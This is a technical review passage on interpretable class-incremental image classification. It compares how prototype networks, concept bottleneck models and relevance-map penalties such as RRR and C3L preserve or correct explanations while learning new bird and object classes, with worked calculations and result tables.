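In ICICLE, a new woodpecker species can't use an old one's head prototype, because that prototype has weight 0 for every species but its own. The new species gets its own prototype, which starts close to the old ones and then changes independently. This duplicates parts, but adapting the new head prototype doesn't directly disturb the old one. In CIP-Net, both species can use the same channel, so any adjustment for the new bird also changes the explanation of the old one. This is why CIP-Net needs the stability term.

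Sharing prototypes does not have to reduce accuracy when all the classes are known in advance. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* introduced ProtoPool, in which classes reuse one another's prototypes. Nauta and colleagues list its accuracy on the 200 bird species as 85.5% with 202 prototypes, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet with 2,000, although sharing is not the only difference between the two systems.

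The evidence is weaker for classes that arrive in sequence. CIP-Net's average task-aware accuracy on four groups of birds is 0.77, compared with 0.65 for ICICLE, but CIP-Net uses the newer backbone. In a preliminary run with ICICLE's ResNet-34, it reached 0.67. Di Valerio and colleagues attribute their improvement mainly to reduced forgetting rather than to the backbone, but on these figures most of the lead disappears when both use the same backbone.

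ICICLE always has new prototypes available for a new species, so its limit is the shared backbone. CIP-Net is limited by its backbone too, and also by its fixed number of channels. As groups accumulate, more channels become important to old species and fewer remain free. The channels' shares at each patch must also add up to 1, so a channel that takes over a patch for a new concept displaces the one that had it before.

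Two hundred bird species don't seem to use up the available channels. The ConvNeXt backbone has 768, and PIP-Net needed 495 of them for all the species together. The number of prototypes also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of classes. PIP-Net used 172 for 37 breeds of cats and dogs, which is between four and five per breed, compared with about two and a half per bird species. Those networks were trained on all their classes at once, however, so training could select an efficient set of parts. A network that learns in sequence has to commit channels to early birds before it has any data on later ones. Nauta and colleagues point out that an extra layer can increase the number of channels, so a designer could add more when they run out. CIP-Net keeps its size fixed, and its longest test on birds, twenty groups of ten species, covers only the same 200 species.

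## How can a layer of named concepts take in new ones?

A layer of named concepts can grow, unlike CIP-Net's fixed pool of channels, which has to accommodate every new bird species. When new species have a feature that isn't listed yet, the designer adds a unit for it. But the old units must keep responding to the features they are named after, and the classifier must learn which old species share the new feature, usually without any photographs of those species.

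### From photograph to concept scores to species

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues split an image classifier into g, which turns a photograph x into k concept scores, and f, which turns those scores into an answer. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the photograph can affect the answer only through the k scores. To classify 200 bird species, they used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a single linear layer for f. If the model wrongly reports black wings, a person can change that score and see how the answer changes. When Koh and colleagues corrected some of the wrong scores, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network.

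They trained the two parts either jointly or one after the other. Joint training minimises the classification error plus λ times the concept error. With λ = 0.01, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Sequential training first fits g to the concept labels and then fits f to g's scores, which is like making λ extremely large. This raised the classification error to 24.3%. But the concept scores were wrong only about 3% of the time, compared with 9.3% for linear readouts of the same attributes from the ordinary network's features. All these models learned the 200 species at once, so none of these figures measures how the concept layer affects later learning.

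A fixed list of attributes also limits which species the model can tell apart. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote. If two species had the same labels for all 112 attributes, a classifier trained on those labels could not tell them apart. A new species may therefore need a new attribute, and someone would have to label photographs for that attribute.

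In 2023, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues introduced the label-free concept bottleneck model, which uses two pretrained models in place of human labels. GPT-3, a language model, lists typical features of each class. CLIP, a vision-language model, turns photographs and phrases into vectors, and the dot product of a photograph's vector and a phrase's vector measures how well the phrase fits the photograph. The backbone stays frozen while training adjusts a linear layer on top of it until each unit's scores follow CLIP's scores for one phrase. Training then fits a final layer in which most weights are zero. Javadi and colleagues built CI-CBM on this design, and each class in it keeps only 35 to 55 non-zero weights.

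### Old species and new concepts

Suppose a label-free model classifies 50 species using 200 concepts, and adding 50 species introduces 150 new concepts. The concept layer gains one row of weights for each new concept, and the final layer grows from 50 × 200 weights to 100 × 350. Photographs of the new species are enough to train the weights for those species, but the 7,500 weights that connect old species to new concepts are harder to set.

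Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning*, give the example of "webbed feet", a concept introduced when the network learns to recognise geese. Ducks, which it learned earlier, also have webbed feet, but the duck photographs are no longer available. Such overlaps are common. Across three image collections, an average of 35.7% of the images that a vision-language model matched to a concept introduced late came from earlier classes.

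### Freezing the old units

The most direct way to protect an old concept is to freeze the weights that compute it. *Concept-Driven Continual Learning* (Yang, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) presents two systems that do this. One, IG-CL (Interpretability Guided Continual Learning), works on an ordinary network. An interpretability tool finds the units in the last feature layer that respond to recognisable concepts, and a search traces the neurons that feed those units. IG-CL then freezes the weights of that whole subnetwork. A sparsity penalty keeps the subnetworks small, leaving more of the network free for later tasks.

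IN2 (Intrinsically Interpretable Neural Network) is a concept bottleneck model. For each new group of classes, it adds concept units, freezes the weights of the existing units and trains the final layer with a regulariser. Yang and colleagues report that IN2 reduced average forgetting by up to 9.1% compared with existing methods.

IN2 did badly when Javadi and colleagues tested it on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. After each phase, they measured its accuracy on all classes seen so far, then averaged these results to get its average incremental accuracy. This was 41.9% with five phases, 27.5% with ten and 17.3% with twenty.

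It would be easy to blame the frozen concepts, but a short calculation points elsewhere. Consider a model that gets 96% of its newest five classes right and everything older wrong. After the first phase its accuracy is 96%, after the second 48%, after the third 32%, and so on. The average over twenty phases is

0.96 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) / 20 = 17.3%

This is IN2's score. The match is what one would expect if the system learned new classes well and the final layer then stopped choosing the old ones, but it does not prove that IN2 behaved this way. If IN2 did, frozen concept units would not have been the obstacle.

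### Letting old units move under a penalty

CI-CBM keeps the backbone frozen and lets the old concept units change slightly. Each phase starts with a new list of concepts. To generate it, Javadi and colleagues give GPT-3 three prompts about each new class, asking for its most important features, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They run each prompt twice, then drop any phrase that is longer than 30 characters, has a text similarity above 0.85 to a class name, or has a similarity above 0.9 to an existing concept.

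The last filter cut the number of concepts nearly in half by the end of a twenty-phase run. It also makes explanations easier to read, because two units for the same feature would split its weight between them. But comparing phrases by their wording carries some risk. If the layer already has "white stripe above the eye", the filter could discard "buff stripe above the eye" as too similar, even if the colour of the stripe separates two sparrows.

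Training then adjusts the concept layer to lower this loss:

loss = − Σ over all concepts of sim(current scores, vision-language scores) − β × Σ over old concepts of sim(current scores, saved scores)

The alignment term pulls each unit towards the scores that SigLIP, a newer model related to CLIP, gives for its phrase. The distillation term pulls each old unit towards the scores that the previous version of the layer gave. Both terms use only the new photographs, so, as in ICICLE, these have to stand in for photographs of the old classes.

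To compute sim for one concept, the program takes the concept's scores on all the new photographs, rescales them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes them and measures the cosine between the two lists. Cubing gives most of the influence to photographs with extreme scores. A rescaled score of 2 is four times as large as a score of 0.5, but its cube is 64 times as large. Because of the rescaling, the loss stays the same if every score for "curved beak" doubles or rises by the same amount. The penalty therefore constrains the pattern of scores across photographs but not their scale, and the final layer can adjust to the new scale when training refits it.

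### Shifted features stand in for old classes

To refit the final layer, CI-CBM needs something to represent the old classes. It stores one vector per class, the mean of that class's backbone features. For each old class it finds the new class with the most similar mean and shifts that class's features across:

stand-in feature = new photograph's feature − new class mean + old class mean

Suppose the backbone computes two numbers per photograph. The old class is ducks, with a stored mean of (2, 5). The closest new class is geese, with three photographs at (5, 4), (4, 5) and (3, 3). The goose mean is (4, 4), so the shift from geese to ducks is (−2, +1). Adding this shift to each goose photograph gives stand-in ducks at (3, 5), (2, 6) and (1, 4), whose mean matches the stored duck mean of (2, 5).

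The stand-ins then pass through the current concept layer. If the new unit for "webbed feet" has weights (0.1, 0.3), it gives them scores of 1.8, 2.0 and 1.3, and the final layer can now learn a weight between ducks and webbed feet. Because the concept layer is linear, the average of these scores, 1.7, equals the average the unit would give to the real duck photographs. But the spread around that average comes from geese, so if drakes and female ducks look very different and the geese all look alike, the stand-ins will vary too little.

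Like ICICLE's old prototypes, the stored means would go out of date if the backbone changed, so CI-CBM needs a frozen one.

Javadi and colleagues tested several versions on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 backbone pretrained on ImageNet. The figures are average incremental accuracies in per cent.

| Version | 5 phases | 10 phases | 20 phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stand-ins and no penalty | 38.0 | 26.2 | 16.9 |
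| Penalty only | 38.0 | 26.3 | 16.9 |
| Stand-ins only | 68.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Stand-ins and penalty (CI-CBM) | 68.8 | 68.8 | 67.8 |
| Old classes' final weights frozen instead | 63.5 | 55.2 | 42.6 |
| Stand-ins built from concept scores | 48.2 | 35.8 | 27.2 |
| All old photographs kept | 70.9 | 72.6 | 73.4 |

Without stand-ins, training pushed the old classes' weights to zero, and their accuracy fell to zero. These scores are close to IN2's even though the old concept units were free to move, which supports the view that IN2's problem was in its final layer. Freezing the final weights of old classes works tolerably when each phase adds twenty classes but poorly when it adds five.

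The version built from concept scores applies the same shift one layer later. Javadi and colleagues had to set an old class's mean score to zero for every concept introduced after that class, so ducks were treated as not having webbed feet if that concept was added later. They also point out that the old scores drift as the concept layer is refitted, so the stored means no longer match the units' outputs.

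### Accuracy hardly depends on the penalty, but the names do

Javadi and colleagues then varied β. They used the pretrained backbone for CIFAR-100. For ImageNet-Subset, which has 100 classes, they trained the backbone from scratch on the first phase and froze it afterwards.

| β | CIFAR-100, 10 phases | ImageNet-Subset, 10 phases | ImageNet-Subset, 20 phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.2 | 64.9 | 66.1 |
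| 0.25 | 68.6 | 65.5 | 66.8 |
| 0.5 | 68.7 | 65.8 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 68.8 | 66.2 | 66.9 |
| 2 | 68.6 | 66.2 | 66.4 |
| 5 | 67.8 | 66.2 | 66.4 |

A moderate penalty helps slightly. The strongest, a β of 5, scores one percentage point below the best setting on CIFAR-100, and no setting does worse. Javadi and colleagues argue that freezing old concepts outright would limit the model's adaptability. A β of 5 is the closest their sweep comes to freezing them, and the loss is still small.

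They also measured concept fidelity, meaning how well a unit still responds to the concept it is labelled with. They compared each unit's scores on all the test photographs with CLIP's scores for every concept in the vocabulary. A unit passes the top-5 test if its label is among the five closest matches. ImageNet-Subset has 979 candidate concepts, so a unit with random scores would pass about 0.5% of the time. The table compares β = 0 with β = 1.

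| | Fidelity without penalty | Fidelity with penalty | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 phases | 76.5 | 87.0 | 68.2 | 68.8 |
| ImageNet-Subset, 10 phases | 41.6 | 74.9 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet-Subset, 20 phases | 23.6 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 66.9 |

In the twenty-phase run without the penalty, more than three quarters of the units failed the test, yet the model was only 0.8 points less accurate. Someone tracking only accuracy would have missed the loss of the explanations. The final layer is refitted in every phase and can use whatever the units compute, even if their outputs don't match their names.

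The units lose their meaning because of the photographs they are trained on. In the twenty-phase run, each later phase brings only three classes. If all three are vehicles, SigLIP's scores for "long fins" reflect accidental differences between the photographs, and without the penalty the "long fins" unit learns to follow those differences. The penalty keeps the unit close to its earlier pattern. Even so, about two units in five failed with the penalty on. Some of those may never have learned their concept well, since a unit added late in the run starts with photographs of just three classes.

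### The frozen backbone sets the limit

The penalty has so little effect on learning new concepts because each term of the loss function concerns one concept, and a concept's score depends only on its own row of weights. The distillation term therefore constrains only the old rows, whatever the value of β. In ICICLE, by contrast, old and new prototypes share a trainable backbone, so a constraint on one also restricts the other.

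But a new concept unit, like a new prototype, cannot add a distinction that the frozen backbone lacks, such as the sparrows' eye stripe. The penalty does not cause this failure, because setting β to zero would not fix it. The penalty did little harm in the β sweep, but there it only stabilised a thin layer after the backbone had stopped learning, so the result does not estimate the harm from a penalty that acts on the backbone itself.

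The size of a network's representation also limits how many independent scores a growing concept layer can produce. Ji and colleagues give the size of the ResNet-18 representation as 512 numbers, and CI-CBM's vocabulary for CIFAR-100 has 872 concepts. All 872 scores are weighted sums of the same 512 numbers, so at most 512 of them can be independent. Once the layer has that many independent units, any further unit names a combination of existing scores. Such a unit can still be useful, because the final layer may use only a few dozen weights per class, and one well-chosen unit can replace a combination that would otherwise need hundreds of weights. The limit helps explain why Javadi and colleagues could remove a random three quarters of the concepts and see accuracy on CIFAR-100 fall only from 68.8% to 65.5%.

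One response is to start with a backbone that already represents almost everything. In *Language Guided Concept Bottleneck Models for Interpretable Continual Learning*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) use CLIP's frozen image encoder as the backbone. Their system, CLG-CBM, uses ChatGPT to describe each new class, selects 100 concepts per task, and trains the concept layer to match CLIP's scores. Much as CI-CBM does, it represents old classes by shifting the features of new ones. It chooses which new class to shift by comparing the old class's name with the new classes' images.

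On CIFAR-100 in ten groups, CLG-CBM ended with 76.8% accuracy over all the classes, compared with 82.1% when it trained on all of them together. When Yu and colleagues removed every protection against forgetting and trained on fifty classes followed by groups of five, final accuracy fell to 11.0%. Since the backbone had not changed, the forgetting took place in the two thin layers above it. Adding a stored mean for each old class brought accuracy back to 69.2%, and the shifted features raised it to 75.9%.

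Adding concepts helped most when classes look alike. With the bird classes split into twenty groups of ten, average incremental accuracy rose from 79.3% with ten concepts per task to 86.1% with a hundred. But the larger vocabulary makes explanations harder to read. For one photograph of a sayornis, a kind of flycatcher, the seven most important concepts together contributed less than the remaining 1,993. One of the seven was "perches quietly on a thin, gnarled branch", which describes the setting rather than the bird. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the generated concepts do not describe anything visible.

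Javadi and colleagues object that such a strong backbone undermines the purpose of the experiment, since a model already trained on a huge collection of images may never be shown anything new. They therefore also trained backbones on the first phase alone. In that setting, they report a gap of 7.5% between their method and the best methods without an interpretability constraint.

They also tested how well the first-phase backbone separates classes by assigning each photograph to the class with the nearest mean. Accuracy was noticeably higher for first-phase classes than for later ones, even on the photographs used to compute the means. The backbone had learned to separate the classes it was trained on, and its features for later classes were less clearly grouped. CI-CBM's concept layer improved accuracy in this setting, so some of the information needed to separate the classes was present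 but poorly arranged. The test cannot show how much was missing.

### Refitting the layers in one calculation

With a frozen backbone and linear layers, there is no need to train in small steps. Lai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning New Concepts, Remembering the Old*, compute the weights directly in their system CONCIL. They use ridge regression, which finds the weights that minimise the squared error plus a small penalty on large weights. For a single feature z and a single concept score c, the answer is

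weight = Σ(z × c) / (Σz² + λ)

The stored sums are totals over photographs, so when new photographs arrive, the program adds their contributions and computes the weight again. The result is the same as if it had kept every old photograph and trained on the old and new ones together. Lai and colleagues call this "absolute knowledge memory".

The guarantee covers the labels that the system had, and a new concept has no labels on old photographs. CONCIL fills the missing entries with zeros, some of which are wrong, and retains them exactly. Suppose the duck photographs contributed 5 to Σz², the goose photographs contribute 4 to Σz² and 3 to Σ(z × c) for "webbed feet", and λ is 1. With zeros for the ducks, the weight is 3/(5 + 4 + 1) = 0.3. If the true duck labels would have added 2 to Σ(z × c), the correct weight is (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. The regression treats the zeros as real labels, so the duck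 photographs count as evidence that birds with their features lack webbed feet.

RetroCBM, the system by Ji and colleagues, recovers the missing scores. A vision-language model scores a phrase by taking the dot product of the phrase's vector e and the photograph's vector u. For the ducks, the regression needs the sum of z × (e · u), which equals e · Σ(z × u). The program can compute and store Σ(z × u) while it still has the photographs, before anyone has thought of the phrase. Suppose one duck photograph has z = 2 and u = (1, 0), and another has z = 1 and u = (0, 1). The stored sum is (2, 1). When "webbed feet" arrives later with e = (0.6, 0.8), the program takes the dot product of e and the stored sum, and gets the exact missing contribution, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The real system also gives every class equal weight.

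RetroCBM also refits the final layer from stored sums, so old classes can use new concepts without stand-ins. Ji and colleagues compared the result with a version that kept the features of every training image, and the largest difference was about one part in a trillion. They also measured the average incremental accuracy of several of the systems on the birds.

| System | Treatment of old concept units | 4 phases | 10 phases | 20 phases |
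|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN2 | frozen | 36.0 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| CONCIL | refitted, zeros for missing labels | 55.2 | 51.7 | 48.5 |
| CI-CBM | moved under a penalty | 67.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| RetroCBM | refitted from stored sums | 72.4 | 74.2 | 75.0 |

CI-CBM and RetroCBM used the same backbone, vocabulary and vision-language model, so the comparison between them is the most reliable. RetroCBM's average rises from 72.4% to 75.0% with more phases because it includes more early tests, which have few species to choose from. The rise does not mean that RetroCBM learns better in smaller steps, since its fit after the last phase does not depend on how the species were grouped.

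Ji and colleagues also found that freezing old classes' explanations reduced accuracy on those classes. Refitting the classes' final weights, instead of freezing them, raised their accuracy by 8.1 to 18.5 points across nine settings. Part of that gain came from the new concepts. When the researchers refitted the weights but let each class use only the concepts known when it arrived, accuracy in the ten-phase runs was 7.4 points lower on birds and 6.6 points lower on aircraft.

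The new units are still far from perfect detectors. Ji and colleagues checked them against human labels for individual bird photographs by measuring how often, within a single species, a photograph that shows an attribute scores higher than one that doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. Units trained only on new photographs scored 49.0%, and units that also used the stored sums scored 53.2%. The units seem to have learned mostly which species tend to have an attribute, and very little about whether it is visible in a given photograph.

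Adding a new concept can go wrong, as a case from the last phase of a four-phase run shows. The concept "yellow crown", which was added late, helped the model identify a prothonotary warbler correctly, adding 1.82 to that species' lead over the hooded warbler. But the concept's unit responded even more strongly to a photograph of a hooded warbler, which the model misidentified as a prothonotary warbler.

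### Do the links between concepts and classes survive?

A unit can keep representing the same concept while the model loses the links between that concept and its classes. *Walking the Web of Concept-Class Relationships in Incrementally Trained Interpretable Models* (Agrawal, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a setting where new classes reuse old concepts and add new ones. For example, a model that has learned to recognise cats by "whiskers" and "four legs" is later trained on golden retrievers, which share "four legs" and add "floppy ears".

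The MuCIL system takes concepts as inputs instead of giving each one its own row of weights. A transformer receives the image and the text vectors of all the concepts known so far, and returns one new vector per concept that mixes visual and textual information. The score for a class is the sum of the dot products between these vectors and the vector for the class's name. Adding a concept only makes the input longer, so the number of trained weights stays the same. One penalty trains the concept vectors so that a single linear map, shared by all concepts, can recover each concept's original text vector. A small shared layer also turns each concept vector into a single score for whether the concept is present.

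Agrawal and colleagues measure the loss of links between concepts and classes, which they call concept-class relationship forgetting. They train a new linear classifier to recognise a group of classes from the concept scores recorded when those classes were new, and note its accuracy. After later training, they repeat this with the same classes and concepts. The forgetting is the drop in accuracy, so a fall from 0.85 to 0.75 gives 0.10. They then average this drop over all pairs of earlier and later stages.

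On a 100-class selection from ImageNet, learned in five groups with 2,000 stored examples for replay, forgetting was 0.145 for a jointly trained concept bottleneck model and 0.017 for MuCIL. On the birds, the figures were 0.036 and 0.010. Giving a model all the concepts at the start did not reduce forgetting, which was 0.163 on the ImageNet classes. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the units for future concepts first learned something spurious and had to change later.

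Low forgetting on this measure means that the scores still contain the information needed to separate the classes, but some scores may no longer match their names. If the "whiskers" and "floppy ears" units swapped meanings, a newly trained classifier would learn the swapped links and reach the same accuracy. The fidelity test that Javadi and colleagues used would detect the swap, so the two measures work best together.

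Another measure, the active concept ratio, shows whether a model uses its new concepts at all. It is the share of the concepts activated by one group's images that were introduced with a particular group. If images from group 3 activate 40 concepts and 10 of them were introduced with group 3, the ratio is 0.25. On CIFAR-100 split into ten groups, a standard concept bottleneck model relied heavily on its early concepts and made little use of later ones. MuCIL activated new concepts most strongly for the classes they were introduced with. It also reused many concepts from the first group, though it somewhat favoured those from the last.

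MuCIL depends on replay for these results. Its final average accuracy on ten groups of birds was 0.76 with 500 stored examples mixed into training, but 0.15 with A-GEM, which uses stored examples only to restrict weight updates. CI-CBM and RetroCBM work without old images because their backbones never change.

The stored examples also have to include concept labels. When Agrawal and colleagues replayed examples with only their class labels, MuCIL's final accuracy on the birds fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.78, but the accuracy of a linear classifier that used only the concept scores fell from 0.79 to 0.14. MuCIL classifies from the full concept vectors rather than the single scores, so it could still recognise birds after the scores meant to explain its answers had lost most of their information.

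## Should a penalty preserve old explanations or correct them?

Some penalties constrain where in a photograph a network finds its evidence, but not which features it computes there. They use a relevance map, which measures how much each region of the photograph contributed to a class's score. A penalty that keeps a woodpecker's map on the head still lets the network change the numbers that describe the head, whereas ICICLE's similarity penalty penalises changes in how closely the head matches a stored prototype. Researchers disagree about whether the target should be the network's own earlier map or regions chosen by something outside the network.

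### Saving the network's own maps

Grad-CAM, a common way of computing these maps, starts from the grid of features in the last convolutional layer. It weights each feature by how much the class's score would rise if the feature increased slightly, averaged over the grid. Each cell's value in the map is the weighted sum of its features, with negative sums set to zero. Suppose a feature that responds to red has a weight of 2 and one that responds to leaves has a weight of −1. A cell with 0.9 of red and 0.1 of leaves gets 1.7, and a cell with 0.1 of red and 0.8 of leaves gets zero because its sum is −0.6.

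Dhar, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning without Memorizing*, used Grad-CAM maps to protect old classes without keeping any old photographs. They passed each new photograph through the saved network and the current one, picked the old class that the current network scored highest, and computed both networks' maps for that class. The penalty was the sum of the absolute differences between the two scaled maps. A network that learned 100 bird species this way, ten at a time, ended with 34.5% accuracy, compared with 17.4% for plain fine-tuning.

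The system also distils the old network's class scores, and the map penalty did little without this distillation. In a test on ImageNet classes, after the network had learned 60 of them, the correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes 97.2% of the time with both methods and 26.8% of the time with the map penalty alone. This may be because a scaled map shows where the evidence for a class lies but not how strong it is.

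Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020) introduced RRR in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*. The method stores a Grad-CAM map with each replay photograph and penalises the absolute difference between that map and the network's current map for the same photograph. A 7 by 7 map takes up only 196 bytes. They tested RRR on a network that learned 100 bird species and then another 100 in groups of ten, with five photographs for each new species. Final accuracy was 19.8% with replay alone and 23.6% with RRR.

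They also checked whether the peak of the map fell on the bird. Right after each group, the peak was on the bird for 80.0% of correct answers with replay alone and 82.1% with RRR, so for roughly one correct answer in five, the strongest evidence was already in the background. By the end of training, the figures had dropped to 68.9% and 70.3%, and the drop was no smaller with RRR. These figures come from test photographs, but the maps that RRR saves from training photographs probably contain similar mistakes.

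### What if the saved map was wrong?

In *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) object that such a penalty preserves these mistakes. A gull's saved explanation may rest on the water behind the bird, as with CIP-Net's sea prototype. If later training starts to move relevance from the water to the bill, the penalty rises and pushes the relevance back to the water. They call this a self-referential drift loop because the network's own faulty explanation becomes the target for its later training.

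One way to loosen the penalty needs no outside information. *Towards Exemplar-Free Continual Learning in Vision Transformers* (Pelosin, Jha and colleagues, 2022) applies a penalty to attention maps, which record how strongly each image patch draws on every other patch. An ordinary penalty treats gained and lost attention alike, but this one counts only losses, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.2 adds to the penalty and a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 adds nothing.

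Over ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes, this one-sided penalty made the network more plastic and kept its stability about the same. The gains in accuracy were small. Task-aware accuracy at the last task rose from 54.6% to 56.0% when Pelosin and colleagues applied the same rule to the network's features, and from 56.9% to 57.3% when they first summed the features along the rows and columns of the grid. The rule lets the network add the gull's bill as evidence, but it still penalises any loss of attention to the water.

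### Targets from outside the network

C3L, the system Elisha and colleagues propose, takes its targets from two other models. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, lists visible features of each class, such as "curved beak". SAM 3, a segmentation model, then marks the pixels that show each feature. The marked areas form the photograph's concept mask, and everything outside it counts as background. An optional filter drops features that SAM 3 finds in fewer than 15% of a class's photographs. Since neither model depends on the classifier, the masks stay the same even as the classifier drifts.

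The loss is

total loss = classification error + λ₁ × concept term + λ₂ × stability term

Minimising the concept term raises relevance inside the mask. The program rescales the relevance map to run from 0 to 1, then adds a penalty of −log(relevance) for each pixel inside the mask. The penalty is 1.61 for a pixel with relevance 0.2 and 0.22 for one with relevance 0.8. Background pixels add nothing to this term, whatever their relevance.

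The stability term applies to the background. It compares the current map with one saved when the photograph entered the replay store:

stability term = 1 − cosine of the angle between the current and saved background maps

Suppose two background pixels had relevance 0.4 and 0.2 in the saved map. If they now have 0.2 and 0.1, both values have halved, so the cosine is 1 and the term is zero. If they have 0.2 and 0.4, the cosine is 0.8 and the term is 0.2. The background can therefore lose relevance without increasing the term, as long as every pixel loses the same proportion.

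This term still relies on the network's own saved map, so C3L partly preserves old explanations. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens existing background cues rather than removing them completely. They chose not to suppress the background outright because the language model may have left out a useful feature, and because surroundings can carry information about things such as scale and pose.

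Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, had earlier used direct suppression to fine-tune a classifier once rather than over a sequence of tasks. Training only to match the masks produced maps that closely resembled them, but accuracy dropped severely, so they added a term that reinforces the classifier's own predictions. They also note that water can be legitimate evidence for a duck, which makes it harder to say which explanations need correcting.

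### Does relevance in the mask crowd out the background?

Although no term in C3L pushes relevance out of the background, Elisha and colleagues propose that the concept term does so indirectly, and call this the crowding-out effect. They compute maps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class's score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. The pixels' relevance adds up to roughly the score. If the mask holds a share ρ of it, then

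background relevance ≈ class score × (1 − ρ)

If the score stays at 10, raising ρ from 0.52 to 0.72 lowers the background's relevance from 4.8 to 2.8. But if the score also rises to about 17, the background's relevance stays at 4.8.

They describe crowding-out as a hypothesis rather than a guarantee. The pixels' relevance adds up to the score only approximately, and some of it can be negative, so relevance can grow in two regions while a third offsets the increase. The concept term also acts on rescaled maps, which have no fixed total, so a map can have high values both inside the mask and across most of the background.

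To test the idea, they followed the first twenty bird species through ten tasks. The mask's share of the score rose from 0.52 after the first task to 0.72 after the last, and the background's share fell from 0.46 to 0.28. This fits the hypothesis, but the two shares add up to about 1 throughout, so one had to fall when the other rose. The measurements also cover only C3L, with no comparison to a network trained without the concept term, so it is unclear how much of the shift that term caused.

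### Separating new learning from forgetting

Elisha and colleagues removed C3L's two terms in turn. They used ViT-B, a vision transformer, kept 1,000 old photographs for replay, and applied both terms only to those photographs. They tested the network on the 200 bird species and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. They split each dataset into ten successive tasks of twenty classes, and the accuracies are task-agnostic.

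Adding the forgetting back to the final accuracy shows how well each version did at its best:

average best-ever accuracy = final accuracy + ((T − 1)/T) × forgetting

For the complete system on birds, this gives 83.65 + 0.9 × 2.92 = 86.3.

| Version | Birds: final | Birds: forgetting | Birds: best-ever | ImageNet-R: final | ImageNet-R: forgetting | ImageNet-R: best-ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
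| Complete C3L | 83.65 | 2.92 | 86.3 | 82.74 | 1.89 | 84.4 |
| Without the stability term | 78.42 | 3.86 | 81.9 | 78.94 | 3.01 | 81.6 |
| Without the concept term | 73.74 | 5.19 | 78.4 | 77.12 | 3.82 | 80.6 |
| Without either (replay alone) | 70.92 | 8.48 | 78.6 | 72.27 | 9.13 | 80.5 |

Adding only the stability term to replay cut forgetting on birds from 8.48 to 5.19 points but did not change best-ever accuracy. The same happened on ImageNet-R. Final accuracy rose in both cases because the network forgot less.

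The concept term was associated with better new learning, and by itself raised best-ever accuracy by 3.3 points on birds and 1.2 on ImageNet-R. Adding the stability term to it raised accuracy by another 4.4 and 2.8 points, respectively. Keeping the background's pattern fixed seems to help new learning only when something else directs relevance towards the right parts. Elisha and colleagues suggest that relevance leaving the background might otherwise settle on accidental features of the newest task.

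Best-ever accuracy is an imperfect measure of new learning because a task may reach its best score some time after the network first learned it. The penalties also apply to a class's photographs only after they enter the replay store. The averages therefore don't show whether the concept term better prepared the backbone for new birds, improved accuracy on each group during later replay, or changed how the network chooses between old and new species.

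The stability term preserves only the background's pattern, so the ablation does not show that preserving maps never helps new learning. Elisha and colleagues also tested a variant of C3L that holds relevance to the saved map both inside and outside the mask. On birds, its final accuracy was 80.13% and its forgetting 3.42, which gives a best-ever accuracy of 83.2%. That is 4.7 points above replay alone and 3.1 below the complete C3L. On ImageNet-R, its best-ever accuracy was 83.0%, which is 2.5 points above replay alone and 1.5 below C3L. On both datasets, preserving the maps gave a higher best-ever accuracy than leaving them free, but a lower one than correcting them.

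Correction has a much larger advantage when the training data contain a misleading cue. In one experiment, visual noise affected a varying share of one class's images but only 1% of images from the other classes, so a network could use noise to identify that class. With a ResNet-18 backbone, RRR reached 31.5% accuracy, C3L reached 64.2%, and a method designed to counter such shortcuts reached 51.4%. This result fits the drift-loop objection, although C3L also had masks showing where the real evidence was.

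### How much comes from the masks?

The masks give C3L information that the other methods lack. GPT-4o-mini identifies the beak as a part of a bird worth examining, and SAM 3 finds it in each photograph. If that information helps a classifier however it is supplied, C3L would score well even if steering explanations did nothing for plasticity.

When Elisha and colleagues applied the concept term to all training photographs instead of only the stored ones, final accuracy on birds reached 87.2%. An ordinary network trained on all 200 species together, without masks, reached 86.1%. Joint training is normally an upper limit for sequential learning, so a system needs some further advantage to exceed it, such as the extra information in the masks.

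They also ran a control without the two outside models, using PartImageNet, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the parts of each object. They trained a ResNet-18 network from scratch on 150 of the collection's classes, split into ten tasks, and in one version they replaced the generated masks with the human outlines. The best-ever column is again calculated with the formula above.

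| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Best-ever accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay alone | 44.21 | 21.45 | 63.5 |
| RRR (saved maps) | 51.34 | 14.92 | 64.8 |
| C3L with generated masks | 59.12 | 10.36 | 68.4 |
| C3L with human part outlines | 58.83 | 10.78 | 68.5 |

The gain clearly doesn't depend on anything specific to GPT-4o-mini or SAM 3. But human outlines are also outside knowledge that neither replay nor RRR had, so this control doesn't resolve the main doubt. The earlier pattern also appeared here, in a network with no pretraining. RRR raised final accuracy by 7.1 points over replay, mostly by reducing forgetting, while its best-ever accuracy was only 1.3 points higher. With the human outlines, best-ever accuracy was 5.0 points higher.

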